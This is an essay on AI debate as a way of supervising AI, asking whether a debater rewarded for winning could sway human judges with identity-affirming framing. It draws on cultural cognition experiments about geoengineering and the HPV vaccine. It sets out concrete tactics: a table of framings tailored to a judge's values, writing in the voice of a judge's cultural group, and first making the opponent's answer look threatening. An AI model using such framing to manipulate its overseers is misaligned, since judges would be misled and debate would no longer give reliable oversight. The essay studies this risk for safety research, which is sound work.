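# Identity-affirming framing of evidence as a persuasion tactic for AI debaters

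## AI debate, its human judges and the idea of identity-affirming framing

AI debate is a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Its inventors meant it for questions too hard for the judge to settle alone. In identity-affirming framing, a speaker leaves the evidence unchanged but presents it in a context that makes accepting it seem to honour the values or standing of the listener's group. The idea comes from research on public disputes over climate change, vaccines and other scientific matters, where people with opposed values often rate the same study very differently. An AI debater rewarded for winning might learn that such framing helps it win. No published experiment appears to have tested this in an AI debate, so the case for expecting it rests on two bodies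 of research that developed separately.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed AI debate as a training game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The agents improve by playing repeatedly, much as a Go program improves by playing copies of itself. After training, a user can take the system's opening answer without staging a debate.

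"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of objection to a point that a person can check, rather than compare every merit of the two places. If both agents are strong, that line is also evidence about the ones they left out, since an agent with a better objection would have used it.

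Irving and colleagues support debate with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. They replace the judge with a fast procedure H that answers yes or no. If one agent offers an answer x to the question q and H checks it, they can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which make up the class NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which is true when the first agent has a statement that no reply can defeat. Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the game can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger than NP, which includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. A modest judge could therefore in principle supervise much stronger agents. But the theorem lets the designer choose an H that suits the problem,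 and a designer can't choose the psychology of human judges in the same way.

With people as judges, the method relies on the premise that, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, the best strategy for both agents should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Their first test used pictures of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as judge. Two programs, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing single pixels of a picture that the judge could not otherwise see. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. Most of the lies that still succeeded passed off other digits as 8s and 9s, a weak spot of this particular judge.

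Researchers compare debate with consultancy to test whether having an opponent is what helps the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) established consultancy as a baseline. In this format, a single AI argues for an assigned answer, which may be false, and the judge may question it but hears no opponent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both formats on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not raise accuracy, which was 51.25% before and 48.75% after. The debaters in this experiment did not know what their judges believed, so they had little basis for tailoring their arguments to those beliefs.

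### Why the judge's biases matter

Irving and colleagues listed first among their reasons to worry the possibility that people believe whatever they want to hear. They had in mind belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion rather than by its logic. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the honest opponent may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They also expected strong debaters to learn to influence the judge's bias, which would serve the truth only if such a bias is easier to reduce than to increase.

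Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone exposes the bias could reach better verdicts than any unaided person, while one who is happy to accept whatever reinforces the bias could reach worse ones. The best debating strategy against the second kind of judge might be "quite malicious". They guessed, from intuition alone, that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, and they did not know on which side people fall. In an example close to identity-affirming framing, they suggested that a system rewarded for whatever its listeners preferred might learn, without any plan to deceive, to express policy arguments in coded racial language because this sounds more convincing.

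In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out that random errors by judges should cancel out over training. Their worry is systematic error, for example from claims that play on human biases or emotions. Their sketch covers only questions about AI research and excludes value judgements, partly because they expect less moral and emotional bias in those questions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists systematic human error as an open problem in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda. Errors that come from group identity would be systematic because they would push all the judges who share an outlook in the same direction.

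There is already good evidence that debaters can exploit a judge's weaknesses, which researchers call judge hacking. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical device: anchoring, fallacious reasoning, jargon or sheer length. Across the four devices, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used one, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. This figure may somewhat overstate the effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only those manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a system to debate mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. The debater acting as critic discovered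 the advantage of length unprompted, writing longer and longer objections and winning almost every time until the researchers imposed word limits. Neither experiment dealt with identity, which has little bearing on a mathematics problem or an invented theft.

### Cultural cognition and the cost of disagreeing with friends

Kahan (2010), in *Fixing the Communications Failure*, opens with a 1950s psychology experiment. Students from two American colleges watched a film of a football game between their teams in which officials made disputed calls against one side. Students from that side's college reported half as many illegal plays as students from the other. Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people treat scientific evidence about risk in much the same way. This view, known as the cultural cognition thesis, is that people's values about how society should be organised shape what they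 believe the facts about risk are.

Studies in this tradition place people on two scales. Hierarchy-egalitarianism runs from respect for rank and authority to a preference for equality. Individualism-communitarianism runs from personal initiative and free markets to collective provision. Most of the experiments contrast hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians. Hierarchical individualists tend to doubt environmental risks, because wide acceptance of those risks would justify restrictions on the commerce and industry they admire and would be an indictment of the people in charge. Egalitarian communitarians already regard commerce and industry as sources of injustice and readily believe that both are dangerous. Kahan reports that these differences explain disagreement over environmental risk more fully than sex, race, income, education or political ideology.

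In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues explain why sensible people might let their values settle a factual question. They argue that one person's beliefs about climate change have no meaningful effect on that person's exposure to it, so being wrong does them almost no harm. But people who break with the prevailing view among their friends and colleagues may lose the trust and support they depend on in daily life. People therefore tend to credit or dismiss evidence according to whether accepting it would set them against their own group, a habit called identity-protective cognition. Kahan and colleagues think it works mostly through unconscious reading of cues. They also do not see it as a sign of poor reasoning, since people who are good at analysing evidence are more skilled at finding support for their group's position and often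 become more polarised.

The argument applies less clearly to a debate judge, who typically decides alone and whose friends will never learn of the verdict. Some judges are also paid to be right. But people who fill in survey questionnaires are unobserved too, and they polarise anyway, as one would expect if the habit is unconscious. Liu and colleagues paid their judges a bonus for correct verdicts, and the judges were still susceptible to rhetoric. A more serious limit is that most factual questions carry no identity meaning, that is, neither answer marks the person who believes it as a particular kind of person. Kahan and colleagues consider polarised issues exceptional, and list power lines and the side effects of antibiotics among the many risks that have not polarised people. On questions like those, a debater would have to supply the identity meaning.

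### Two channels

Kahan and colleagues derive from this account a two-channel model of science communication. Channel 1 carries information content, meaning the findings and what a listener needs to understand them. Channel 2 carries cultural meaning, the cues people use to tell whether a position fits their commitments, such as who else holds it, what feelings it stirs and what kind of story it belongs to. A message with flawless content on Channel 1 can still fail because some listeners gather from Channel 2 that agreeing would estrange them from their community. In that case more data will not help and may harden their resistance.

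The practical advice is to keep the first channel, the information itself, constant and repair the second, its cultural meaning. In the geoengineering experiment, the same climate study divided opposed groups less when they had first read about a technological response to warming. Kahan says explicitly that the purpose is to get people to consider the evidence with an open mind, not to accept any particular conclusion. A debater has a different purpose because its reward depends on the verdict, and the two-channel model gives no reason to think the technique works only for speakers who are right.

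### Four forms of identity-affirming framing

The definition given at the outset covers at least four techniques. First, a speaker can pair the evidence with an implication that the listener welcomes. Kahan's example is to mention nuclear power to individualists as one response to climate change; for egalitarians wary of nanotechnology, the counterpart is to mention its use in protecting the environment. Second, a speaker can present the evidence through someone whom the listener recognises as sharing their group's outlook. Kahan and other colleagues tried this in an experiment on the HPV vaccine, where changing which expert made which argument changed how far opposed groups disagreed. Third, a speaker can state the evidence in the terms that the listener's group uses for right and wrong. Fourth, a speaker can first acknowledge something that the listener values, so that the evidence seems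 less threatening.

A hypothetical case shows the differences. Two AI systems debate whether the groundwater under a farming valley has fallen since 2005. The judge is a hierarchical individualist who has never heard of the valley but may suspect that a claim of falling groundwater will be used to argue for restricting farmers. The debater arguing that the groundwater has fallen has one good piece of evidence.

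| Presentation | What the debater writes |
|---|---|
| Plain | Forty monitoring wells show that the water table fell by three metres between 2005 and 2025. |
| Congenial implication | Forty monitoring wells show that the water table fell by three metres between 2005 and 2025. A shortage like that strengthens the case for letting farmers own their water and trade it. |
| Congenial source | The valley's ranchers' association has checked the readings and accepts them: forty monitoring wells show that the water table fell by three metres between 2005 and 2025. |
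| Moral vocabulary | Responsible owners keep honest accounts of what they will hand on to their children. Here is the valley's: forty monitoring wells show that the water table fell by three metres between 2005 and 2025. |
| Prior affirmation | Hard work and self-reliance built this valley, and no answer to this question takes anything away from that. Forty monitoring wells show that the water table fell by three metres between 2005 and 2025. |

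The wells, the dates and the three metres are the same in every row, but the added words suit only one kind of judge. An egalitarian communitarian might well object to private ownership of water, so a debater needs to know or guess the judge's values before it can use the tactic.

Identity-affirming framing differs from flattery. A flatterer would write that a judge this perceptive will immediately see the force of the readings, which would work equally well for any claim and any judge. Prior affirmation is the closest to flattery, but it concerns what the judge's group stands for, not how clever the judge is.

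Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is more closely related to identity-protective cognition. But the judge in the example has no belief about this valley to confirm, and could still resist the readings because of what they seem to imply about farmers. An experiment can separate the two explanations by keeping the evidence and the judge's prior belief fixed and changing only the implication. Of the two, only identity-protective cognition would explain a change in how the judge rates the evidence.

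The debater also does not change the evidence, as it would by leaving out ten wells where the water had held steady. But the distinction between framing and evidence is less clear here than the definition suggests. Ranchers have an obvious interest in denying a shortage, so their acceptance of the readings gives anyone, whatever their values, a reason to trust the readings more. If citing ranchers persuaded the judge, part of the effect could be good reasoning, and an experimenter would have to separate that part out before attributing the rest to identity.

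## The geoengineering experiment on the acceptance of climate evidence

The best-known experiment on identity-affirming framing paired evidence with an implication that only some readers would welcome. In the summer of 2011, Kahan and colleagues asked people in the United States and England to judge a climate study after reading a news story about a remedy for climate change. Some read about tighter limits on emissions, and others read about geoengineering, which is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, such as taking carbon dioxide out of the air or reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Geoengineering suited the experiment because it would be needed only if climate change were real and harmful, but it also carries a message about human ingenuity that hierarchical individualists tend to like.

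### What people read and how they rated it

The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,500 adults in each country. The researchers excluded 171 people who finished in under six minutes, too fast to have done the reading properly, which left 1,431 Americans and 1,398 English participants. They used twelve questions to place each person on the two worldview scales. For example, agreeing that "society as a whole has become too soft and feminine" counted towards hierarchy, and agreeing that the government "interferes far too much in our everyday lives" counted towards individualism.

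All participants read the same excerpt, which drew on two real papers but was attributed to a fictitious journal called *Nature Science*. It reported that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so even capping it at 450 to 600 parts per million would not prevent coastal flooding and droughts like those of the 1930s Dust Bowl. The excerpt did not recommend any policy.

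Participants read the news story first. In the emission-limits version, a fictional American Academy of Geophysical Scientists responded to the study by calling for a ceiling lower than the United Nations' target of 450 parts per million. The pictures showed smokestacks and a group of Indian women under a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner. In the geoengineering version, the same academy called for investment in technology as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. The pictures showed carbon scrubbers in a mountain wilderness and a vessel spraying clouds to make them more reflective. People in the control condition read about a town that required property developers to post bonds for traffic lights. According to both climate stories, the study's researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had no connection with the academy.

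Participants then rated how convincing they found the study, from 0 to 10. They also said how much they agreed that its authors were biased, that its computer models were unreliable and that policymakers should wait for more research. Kahan and colleagues combined the four answers into a scale of study validity. Zero on the scale is the average score, and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. They built a second scale in the same way to measure belief in climate change and concern about it.

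### Three predictions and the result

Kahan and colleagues compared three models of risk perception. If people weigh information rationally, both climate stories should make the study look sounder than the control story does, because independent experts had read and relied on it. If fear and wishful thinking drive people's reactions, both stories should make it look weaker. The alarm in the emission-limits story would provoke denial, and the geoengineering story would add the false hope of an easy fix, which critics of geoengineering research call moral hazard. The third model, Kahan's own, treats people as cultural evaluators who consider what holding a belief would imply about them. It predicts little change on average, because opposed groups should move in opposite directions. It also predicts a wider gap between those groups after the emission-limits story than after the geoengineering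 story.

On average, people who read the geoengineering story rated the study only 0.06 standard deviations higher than people who read the control story (p = 0.18, meaning that if the story had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 18 times in 100). Their concern about climate change was also slightly higher, by 0.13 standard deviations (p < 0.01), which is the opposite of what moral hazard would predict. Hierarchical and individualist values together accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings of the study, while the stories on their own accounted for almost none.

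The evidence for Kahan's model lies in how the two groups responded to the two climate stories. Hierarchical individualists rated the study 0.17 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the emission-limits story (p = 0.03). Egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower (p = 0.01). For this comparison, the first group comprised everyone in the top half of both worldview scales and the second everyone in the bottom half of both. People with more pronounced values differed more. The regression coefficients in the 2012 working paper imply roughly the following ratings for someone one standard deviation from the average on both scales:

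| News story read first | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission limits | −0.84 | +0.88 | 1.72 |
| Traffic lights (control) | −0.73 | +0.67 | 1.40 |
| Geoengineering | −0.58 | +0.62 | 1.20 |

The gap was smallest after the geoengineering story, but the difference from the control condition was too small to rely on. Kahan and colleagues call the polarisation in those two conditions comparable and claim a reduction only relative to the emission-limits story. The pattern appeared in both countries and was stronger in the United States, where people were more polarised to begin with.

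All these group figures come from the working paper, which Kahan and colleagues labelled a preliminary draft. *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) is the final version. Its abstract gives the same sample sizes and main findings, including the slight rise in concern, but no figures for the separate groups. It also states more boldly that awareness of geoengineering "offset" polarisation, without mentioning the comparison condition.

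The choice of comparison matters for AI debate. Kahan and colleagues argue that the control condition has no counterpart in real life, because people hear about climate science in the middle of arguments over what to do about it. That is fair for climate change, but a debate about an obscure factual question can easily start from something like the control condition. The judge in the groundwater example may have heard nothing about restrictions on farmers, in which case the debater chooses between a congenial frame and no frame. The experiment gives no firm evidence that a congenial frame helps more than no frame.

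### How much could this move a verdict?

The effect was modest even against the emission-limits story. Letting the influence of people's values vary with the story they had read raised the share of variation explained from 27% to 28%. In a debate, a shift of 0.17 standard deviations would move about 7 judges in 100 from one verdict to the other, if judges' assessments follow a bell curve and are evenly split to begin with. That is close to the 8.6 percentage points by which rhetorical devices moved verdicts in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The conversion to verdicts is only rough, though, since nobody in the geoengineering experiment had to choose between two answers.

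People's wider beliefs were harder to change than their ratings of a single study. The gap between the two groups in belief and concern about climate change did not differ significantly between conditions. Kahan and colleagues had not expected one piece of evidence to change opinions that people had held for years. A debate judge may be in a different position, because on an unfamiliar question the judge may know little beyond the exhibits in the debate. A small change in how the judge rates one exhibit could then decide the verdict, though the experiment did not test this.

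### A frame that wins one judge can lose another

Egalitarian communitarians lowered their ratings of the study about as much as hierarchical individualists raised theirs. Kahan explained why one might expect this in a blog post for the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group he led at Yale. Egalitarian communitarians find climate science agreeable because it implies that industry must be restrained, and geoengineering weakens that message. Kahan compared it to offering "atmospheric liposuction" to people who had been recommending a diet.

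Kahan and colleagues count the shifts in both groups as a success because they wanted the groups to judge the evidence more alike. A debater who wants the judge to accept the study would gain with one kind of judge and lose about as much with the other. With judges drawn at random from the public, the debater would gain almost nothing on average.

A debater that knows the judge's values could do better than Kahan and colleagues' geoengineering story did, because it can choose a frame for each judge. It could mention geoengineering to a hierarchical individualist and emission limits to an egalitarian communitarian, since the table shows that each rates the study highest after reading that story. But on a panel with both kinds of judge, the debater would have to choose one frame, and its gains with some judges would tend to be offset by losses with others.

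### Skuce's objection

The published abstract describes geoengineering as a possible supplement to cutting emissions. In *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, an article for the website Skeptical Science, Skuce (2015) objected that the news story participants read was quite different. It called limiting emissions "a wasteful and futile strategy" and presented geoengineering as a way to spare consumers and businesses the heavy costs of regulation. It did not suggest that geoengineering might not work.

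Skuce compared this with what scientists were saying at the time. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated that capturing carbon dioxide from the air would cost $400 to $1,000 per tonne, much more than the generally accepted cost of cutting emissions. Reflecting sunlight would be cheap, but countries would have to agree on who controlled the temperature and how to compensate those harmed. Skuce guessed that hierarchical individualists would have been less keen on geoengineering if they had known that it could involve carbon taxes, global governance and heavy reliance on climate models. The article also cites a Brookings Institution poll in which people who denied that the planet was warming overwhelmingly thought that adding materials to the atmosphere would do more harm than good. Skuce interpreted the experiment as showing that misinformation can change opinions about climate change,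 but not whether accurate information about geoengineering would do the same.

Kahan did not join the discussion under the article. His closest thing to a reply is in the working paper, where he and his colleagues call the feasibility and risks of geoengineering open questions and say their argument assumes only that scientists will and should investigate it. That would answer the accusation that they were promoting geoengineering, but not Skuce's complaint, which is about the text that participants read.

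Skuce also noticed that the emission-limits story called for a ceiling of 175 parts per million, and took this for a typing error because so low a concentration would return the planet to the depths of an ice age. Few readers may have spotted the problem, but any who did had a good reason, unrelated to their identity, to distrust the academy. This matters because the main finding depends on a comparison with this story.

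The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use the experiment as a guide to honest public communication, but it is less damaging to the suspicion that an AI debater could exploit identity. A debater rewarded only for winning has no reason to prefer an accurate frame to a flattering one, and the experiment found that a flattering frame shifted ratings. How much of the effect would remain if the debater had to describe geoengineering accurately, including its costs, is untested.

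### Identity or reasonable inference?

One can also accept the result but dispute its explanation. In *You can change the minds of climate change skeptics. Here's how* (2015), written for the public on the political science site Good Authority, Kahan argued that the stories about emission limits and geoengineering were logically no more relevant to the study's validity than the story about traffic lights. If he is right, a reader whose rating of the study depends on the story must be responding to something other than evidence.

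But the stories did contain some evidence, because in both a scientific academy had read the study and taken it seriously. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge, when deriving the rational model's prediction, that a rational reader would probably count independent experts' acceptance of the findings as a reason to trust them. The strength of that reason depends on whether the experts would have accepted the study anyway because it suited their politics. A hierarchical individualist who already suspects climate scientists of wanting to regulate industry will learn little from an academy that accepts the study and calls for regulation. If the academy instead recommends technology, it looks less partisan, so its acceptance should count for more.

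Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how this could work without any wish to protect an identity. After an endorsement, the odds that the study is sound equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the chance that these experts would endorse a sound study to the chance that they would endorse an unsound one. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and thinks that academics who favour regulation would endorse a sound study 90% of the time and an unsound one 80% of the time. The ratio is 1.125, and the reader's confidence in the study rises from 50% to 53%. If the reader thinks that academics who favour technology would also endorse a sound study 90% of the time but an unsound one only 50% of the time, the ratio is 1.8 and confidence rises to 64%. An egalitarian communitarian who suspects geoengineering enthusiasts of serving industry would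 instead be persuaded more by the academics who favour regulation. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern that Kahan and colleagues found, including little change on average.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two designs that researchers commonly use to show that people reason towards politically welcome conclusions. In one, participants see the same methods lead to either a welcome or an unwelcome result. In the other, they see the same information endorsed by either a friendly or an unfriendly source. Each design supports a conclusion about motives only if changing the result or the source affects people's reasoning solely through their motives, a condition called excludability. They argue that this condition often fails because the change also affects other things that bear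 on reasoning, such as how credible the information seems given what people already believe.

The geoengineering experiment is close to the second design, in which the study and its authors stay the same while the politics of the outside experts who vouch for it vary. As a precaution, Kahan and colleagues told readers that the study's authors had no connection with the academy. Readers therefore had no direct grounds for revising their opinion of the authors, and one of the four ratings was specifically about whether the authors were biased. But readers may not fully separate the two groups of scientists. *Learning from and about scientists*, by Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, found that telling people about the scientific consensus changed how they saw climate scientists as well as climate change. Reading about what one group of scientists recommends could likewise change what people think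 scientists in general want.

Identity may still have played a part. Experiments that try to isolate this motive suggest that it matters only sometimes. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports tests of how American partisans responded to evidence on factual claims about the Affordable Care Act, a US health reform. In ordinary conditions, partisans moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side. When the experiment first made them feel adversarial, they became more likely to dismiss unwelcome evidence and ended up disagreeing with the claims more than before. An AI debate is adversarial by design, but the conflict is between the debaters, and the judge has no side to defend at the start.

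The two explanations make different predictions about an AI debater. In the groundwater example, the debater adds that a shortage strengthens the case for letting farmers own and trade their water. The judge knows that the debater was told to argue this side and will be rewarded for winning, so the remark is not evidence about whether the well readings are accurate. If hierarchical individualists in the geoengineering experiment were making a reasonable inference about the academy, a judge reasoning the same way should give the remark no weight. If they were responding to a reduced threat to their identity, the remark could still persuade the judge, whoever made it. An experimenter could test this by having a debater with an obvious stake make the remark in some debates and a neutral expert make it in others.

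### Solution aversion

Separate research tested a simpler version of the same idea, that people deny a problem when they dislike the usual remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014) reported four studies in *Solution Aversion*. Republicans endorsed free-market ideology more strongly than Democrats did, with average scores of 82 and 59, and expected action on climate change to do more harm to the economy. In an experiment, Campbell and Kay varied the remedy that accompanied a statement from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the science when the remedy was government regulation, and 55% agreed when it was friendly to the free market.

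This difference of 33 percentage points is much larger than any in the geoengineering experiment. It again compares a welcome remedy with an unwelcome one, so it does not show how far either moved Republicans from the view they would have held if no remedy had been mentioned. The fourth study, on crime, found that people on the left can react in the same way. In that study, the sceptics were supporters of gun control. Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

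Campbell attributes the effect to a person's own ideology, and told VICE News that it is "not about being a part of a group". Kahan attributes it to people's ties to a group, although they need not think of themselves as members of a political camp. In another post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan doubted that many people define themselves by ideology at all, and treated values as a convenient indicator of the friends and associates whose good opinion they depend on. Campbell's version is more worrying for AI debate, because it would apply even to a judge whose friends never learn of the verdict.

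### Later tests

A recent large test suggests that effects of this size are not typical of climate messages. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten prominent messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Five earlier replication studies had found only limited evidence for three of these strategies. Campbell and Kay are coauthors, and the project let the original researchers revise their messages, so solution aversion was probably one of the ten. Six messages each changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of them increased donations to environmental causes.

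The megastudy's messages worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans. Only 12 of 90 tests showed a significant difference by party, and chance alone would produce four or five. If tailoring a climate message to conservatives were as powerful as the 2014 experiment suggests, the differences should have been clearer. But the comparison is inexact, because Voelkel and colleagues compared each message with a control, while Campbell and Kay compared two opposite remedies, which would make any effect look larger. The megastudy also measured general attitudes to climate change, whereas the geoengineering experiment measured how people rated a particular piece of evidence.

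Most later work on geoengineering has tested whether hearing about it weakens support for cutting emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, gave people real money to make choices with and found no significant effect of information about reflecting sunlight. Their statistical tests also counted against an effect large enough to matter. This agrees with Kahan and colleagues' finding on moral hazard, but it provides little evidence about whether the information changes how people judge climate science.

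Fairbrother (2016), in *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, tested whether learning about geoengineering changes people's trust in climate science, using survey experiments with a representative sample of people in Britain. A brief introduction to reflecting sunlight left most people's trust unchanged, but raised it among political conservatives who had first been asked whether they would pay taxes on polluting energy. Fairbrother took this as partial support for the theory that conservatives distrust climate science because they dislike state regulation.

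The information in Fairbrother's experiment, like the geoengineering story, helped when people had a threatening remedy to contrast it with. In both experiments, the congenial frame seems to have undone some of the damage done by an uncongenial one, and neither gives good reason to think that it adds much otherwise. An AI debater might therefore gain most from the tactic on questions that are already politically charged, or after its opponent has made one answer look like a threat to the judge's values. It could also create these conditions itself by first persuading the judge that the opponent's answer has an unwelcome meaning.

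## The HPV vaccine, Zika and how neutral questions acquire identity meaning

Most questions have no identity meaning, so a debater trying to exploit the judge's identity would have to supply one, in perhaps a few hundred words. Experiments by Kahan and colleagues give some idea of how easy that is. One used the HPV vaccine, which had just become controversial in the United States, and a later one deliberately tied Zika, then a new disease, to old political disputes.

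### An experiment with four invented experts

The human papillomavirus (HPV) is a common sexually transmitted virus and the main cause of cervical cancer. Soon after US regulators approved a vaccine in 2006, federal health officials recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12, and states began to consider making it compulsory for school pupils. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, tested what leads people to think such a programme safe or dangerous. They expected hierarchical people to see more risk because vaccinating schoolgirls could seem to condone sex that traditional norms forbid, and individualists to see more risk because a compulsory programme interferes with personal choice. But the question was still new, and Kahan (2007), in *Cultural Advocacy and the HPV Vaccine*, thought many people would not yet have the kind of gut reaction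 to it that they had to climate change or guns.

The experiment involved 1,538 American adults. One group of 254 gave their opinions after reading only that public health experts disagreed about vaccinating all girls. A second group of 252 first read two opposing arguments. The argument for vaccination was that the vaccine protects against the types of HPV behind 70% of the cancers the virus causes, that regulators had certified it as safe, and that few girls know what HPV is, so the vaccine would hardly encourage them to have sex. The argument against was that cervical cancer makes up less than 1% of American cancer cases, that the vaccine does nothing about the other 30% of cancers from HPV, that it could have unknown side effects, and that girls would feel protected and take more sexual risks. Everyone then answered seven questions, which the researchers combined into a four-point scale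 where a higher score means the person sees more risk and less benefit.

The remaining 1,032 people read the same two arguments, each under the photograph and book titles of a fictional professor. There were four professors, one for each combination of values. The hierarchical individualist had written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*. The egalitarian communitarian's books included *People Before Profit!*, the hierarchical communitarian's included *The Limits of Individual Rights*, and the egalitarian individualist had written *A Free Market Defense of Workplace Equality*. All four were white men, so that race and sex could not affect the comparison. Kahan and colleagues assigned the professors to the arguments at random, which gave 12 possible pairings.

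To measure how well a pairing suited a particular reader, they treated the two worldview scales as the axes of a map. The distance between a reader and an advocate is

d = √((H₁ − H₂)² + (I₁ − I₂)²)

where H₁ and I₁ are the reader's scores for hierarchy and individualism, and H₂ and I₂ are the advocate's. The advocates' scores came from earlier tests in which other people guessed how each man would answer the questionnaire. A reader's "cultural affinity", A, is the distance to the advocate who supports vaccination minus the distance to the advocate who opposes it, so it is positive when the opponent is closer. The fitted model for these 1,032 people was

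perceived risk = 1.43 + 0.42H + 0.14I + 0.19A

Suppose a reader and the vaccine's opponent both score 2.8 on each scale, while the vaccine's supporter scores 2.2 on each. The reader's distance is 0 from the opponent and 0.85 from the supporter, so A is 0.85 and the pairing adds about 0.16 to the reader's perceived risk. If the two advocates swap scores, A becomes −0.85 and the pairing subtracts about 0.16.

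The next table gives the estimates for people one standard deviation from the average on both scales.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without named advocates | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each side's usual advocate | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Advocates equally close to the reader | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
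| Advocates swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

After reading balanced arguments, both groups saw more risk in the vaccine, but the increase was more than twice as large among hierarchical individualists, which widened the gap between the groups. The gap was widest when a hierarchical individualist attacked the vaccine and an egalitarian communitarian defended it. When the same two men swapped sides, the gap shrank until it was too small to distinguish from zero. Both groups still saw far more risk than people who had read no arguments, but they now responded to the arguments in much the same way.

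These figures are estimates from a statistical model. With 1,032 people spread over 12 pairings, only about 20 hierarchical individualists can have seen each pairing, so the estimates for the extreme cases depend on the model's assumption that a unit of affinity has the same effect on everybody. The surveys also ran in two waves, in April and August 2007, and only the second included named advocates. The fall from 0.83 to 0.16 compares people surveyed in August and is statistically significant. The rise from 0.57 to 0.83 is less certain because it compares people surveyed four months apart, in a year when the vaccine was often in the news.

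### What a borrowed voice could achieve

An AI system can write in the voice of any of these four professors, and it would need little text to do so, since readers could place a stranger on the cultural map from a face and four book titles. But the table overstates what a debater could gain. For a hierarchical individualist, the most and least favourable pairings differed by 0.34 points, and that difference required both advocates to change places. A debater controls only its own distance from the judge. If it moved from the far corner of the map to the judge's position while its opponent stayed in place, the effect under the model would be about half as large, or 0.17 points on a four-point scale. Reading the two arguments without names attached had moved the average person by 0.50 points.

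An AI debater might also gain nothing by adopting the voice of a cultural group. Readers believed that the advocates were male university professors who had published books, and could assume that they meant what they wrote. An AI debater has no such history and belongs to no cultural group, and the judge knows that it was told which answer to defend. Whether the tactic would work depends largely on why people trusted the advocates who shared their values. Kahan and colleagues did not establish the reason, but they suggest testing whether shared values make a speaker seem more knowledgeable, honest or likeable. An effect that depends on perceived honesty might disappear once the judge knows that the sides were assigned, whereas one that depends on liking could survive.

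The result with swapped advocates can be explained in two ways. When a conservative defends a vaccine that most conservatives oppose, readers have some reason to think the evidence persuaded him. Kahan prefers the explanation that he is vouching for the position, which shows other conservatives that they can hold it without alienating their friends. Neither explanation applies to an AI debater that would have defended the opposite answer if instructed to.

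Kahan and colleagues advised against arranging such surprises. People know that interested parties try to manipulate what trusted figures appear to believe, and those who suspect manipulation may take it as a sign that the position is weak. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig calls this the Orwell effect. In 2007, for example, the conservative governor of Texas, Rick Perry, ordered that schoolgirls be vaccinated. He seemed like an ideal person to reassure other conservatives until the press discovered that Merck, the vaccine's manufacturer, had contributed to his campaign. The state legislature then overturned the order. Kahan and colleagues recommended finding sincere advocates with varied outlooks on both sides, which is closest to the table row with a gap of 0.50.

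A judge in an AI debate knows without a journalist's help that the debater has something to gain. But Perry's announcement was front-page news, whereas the judge may not notice a debater's choice of vocabulary or examples, and would then have no reason to be suspicious of it.

### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

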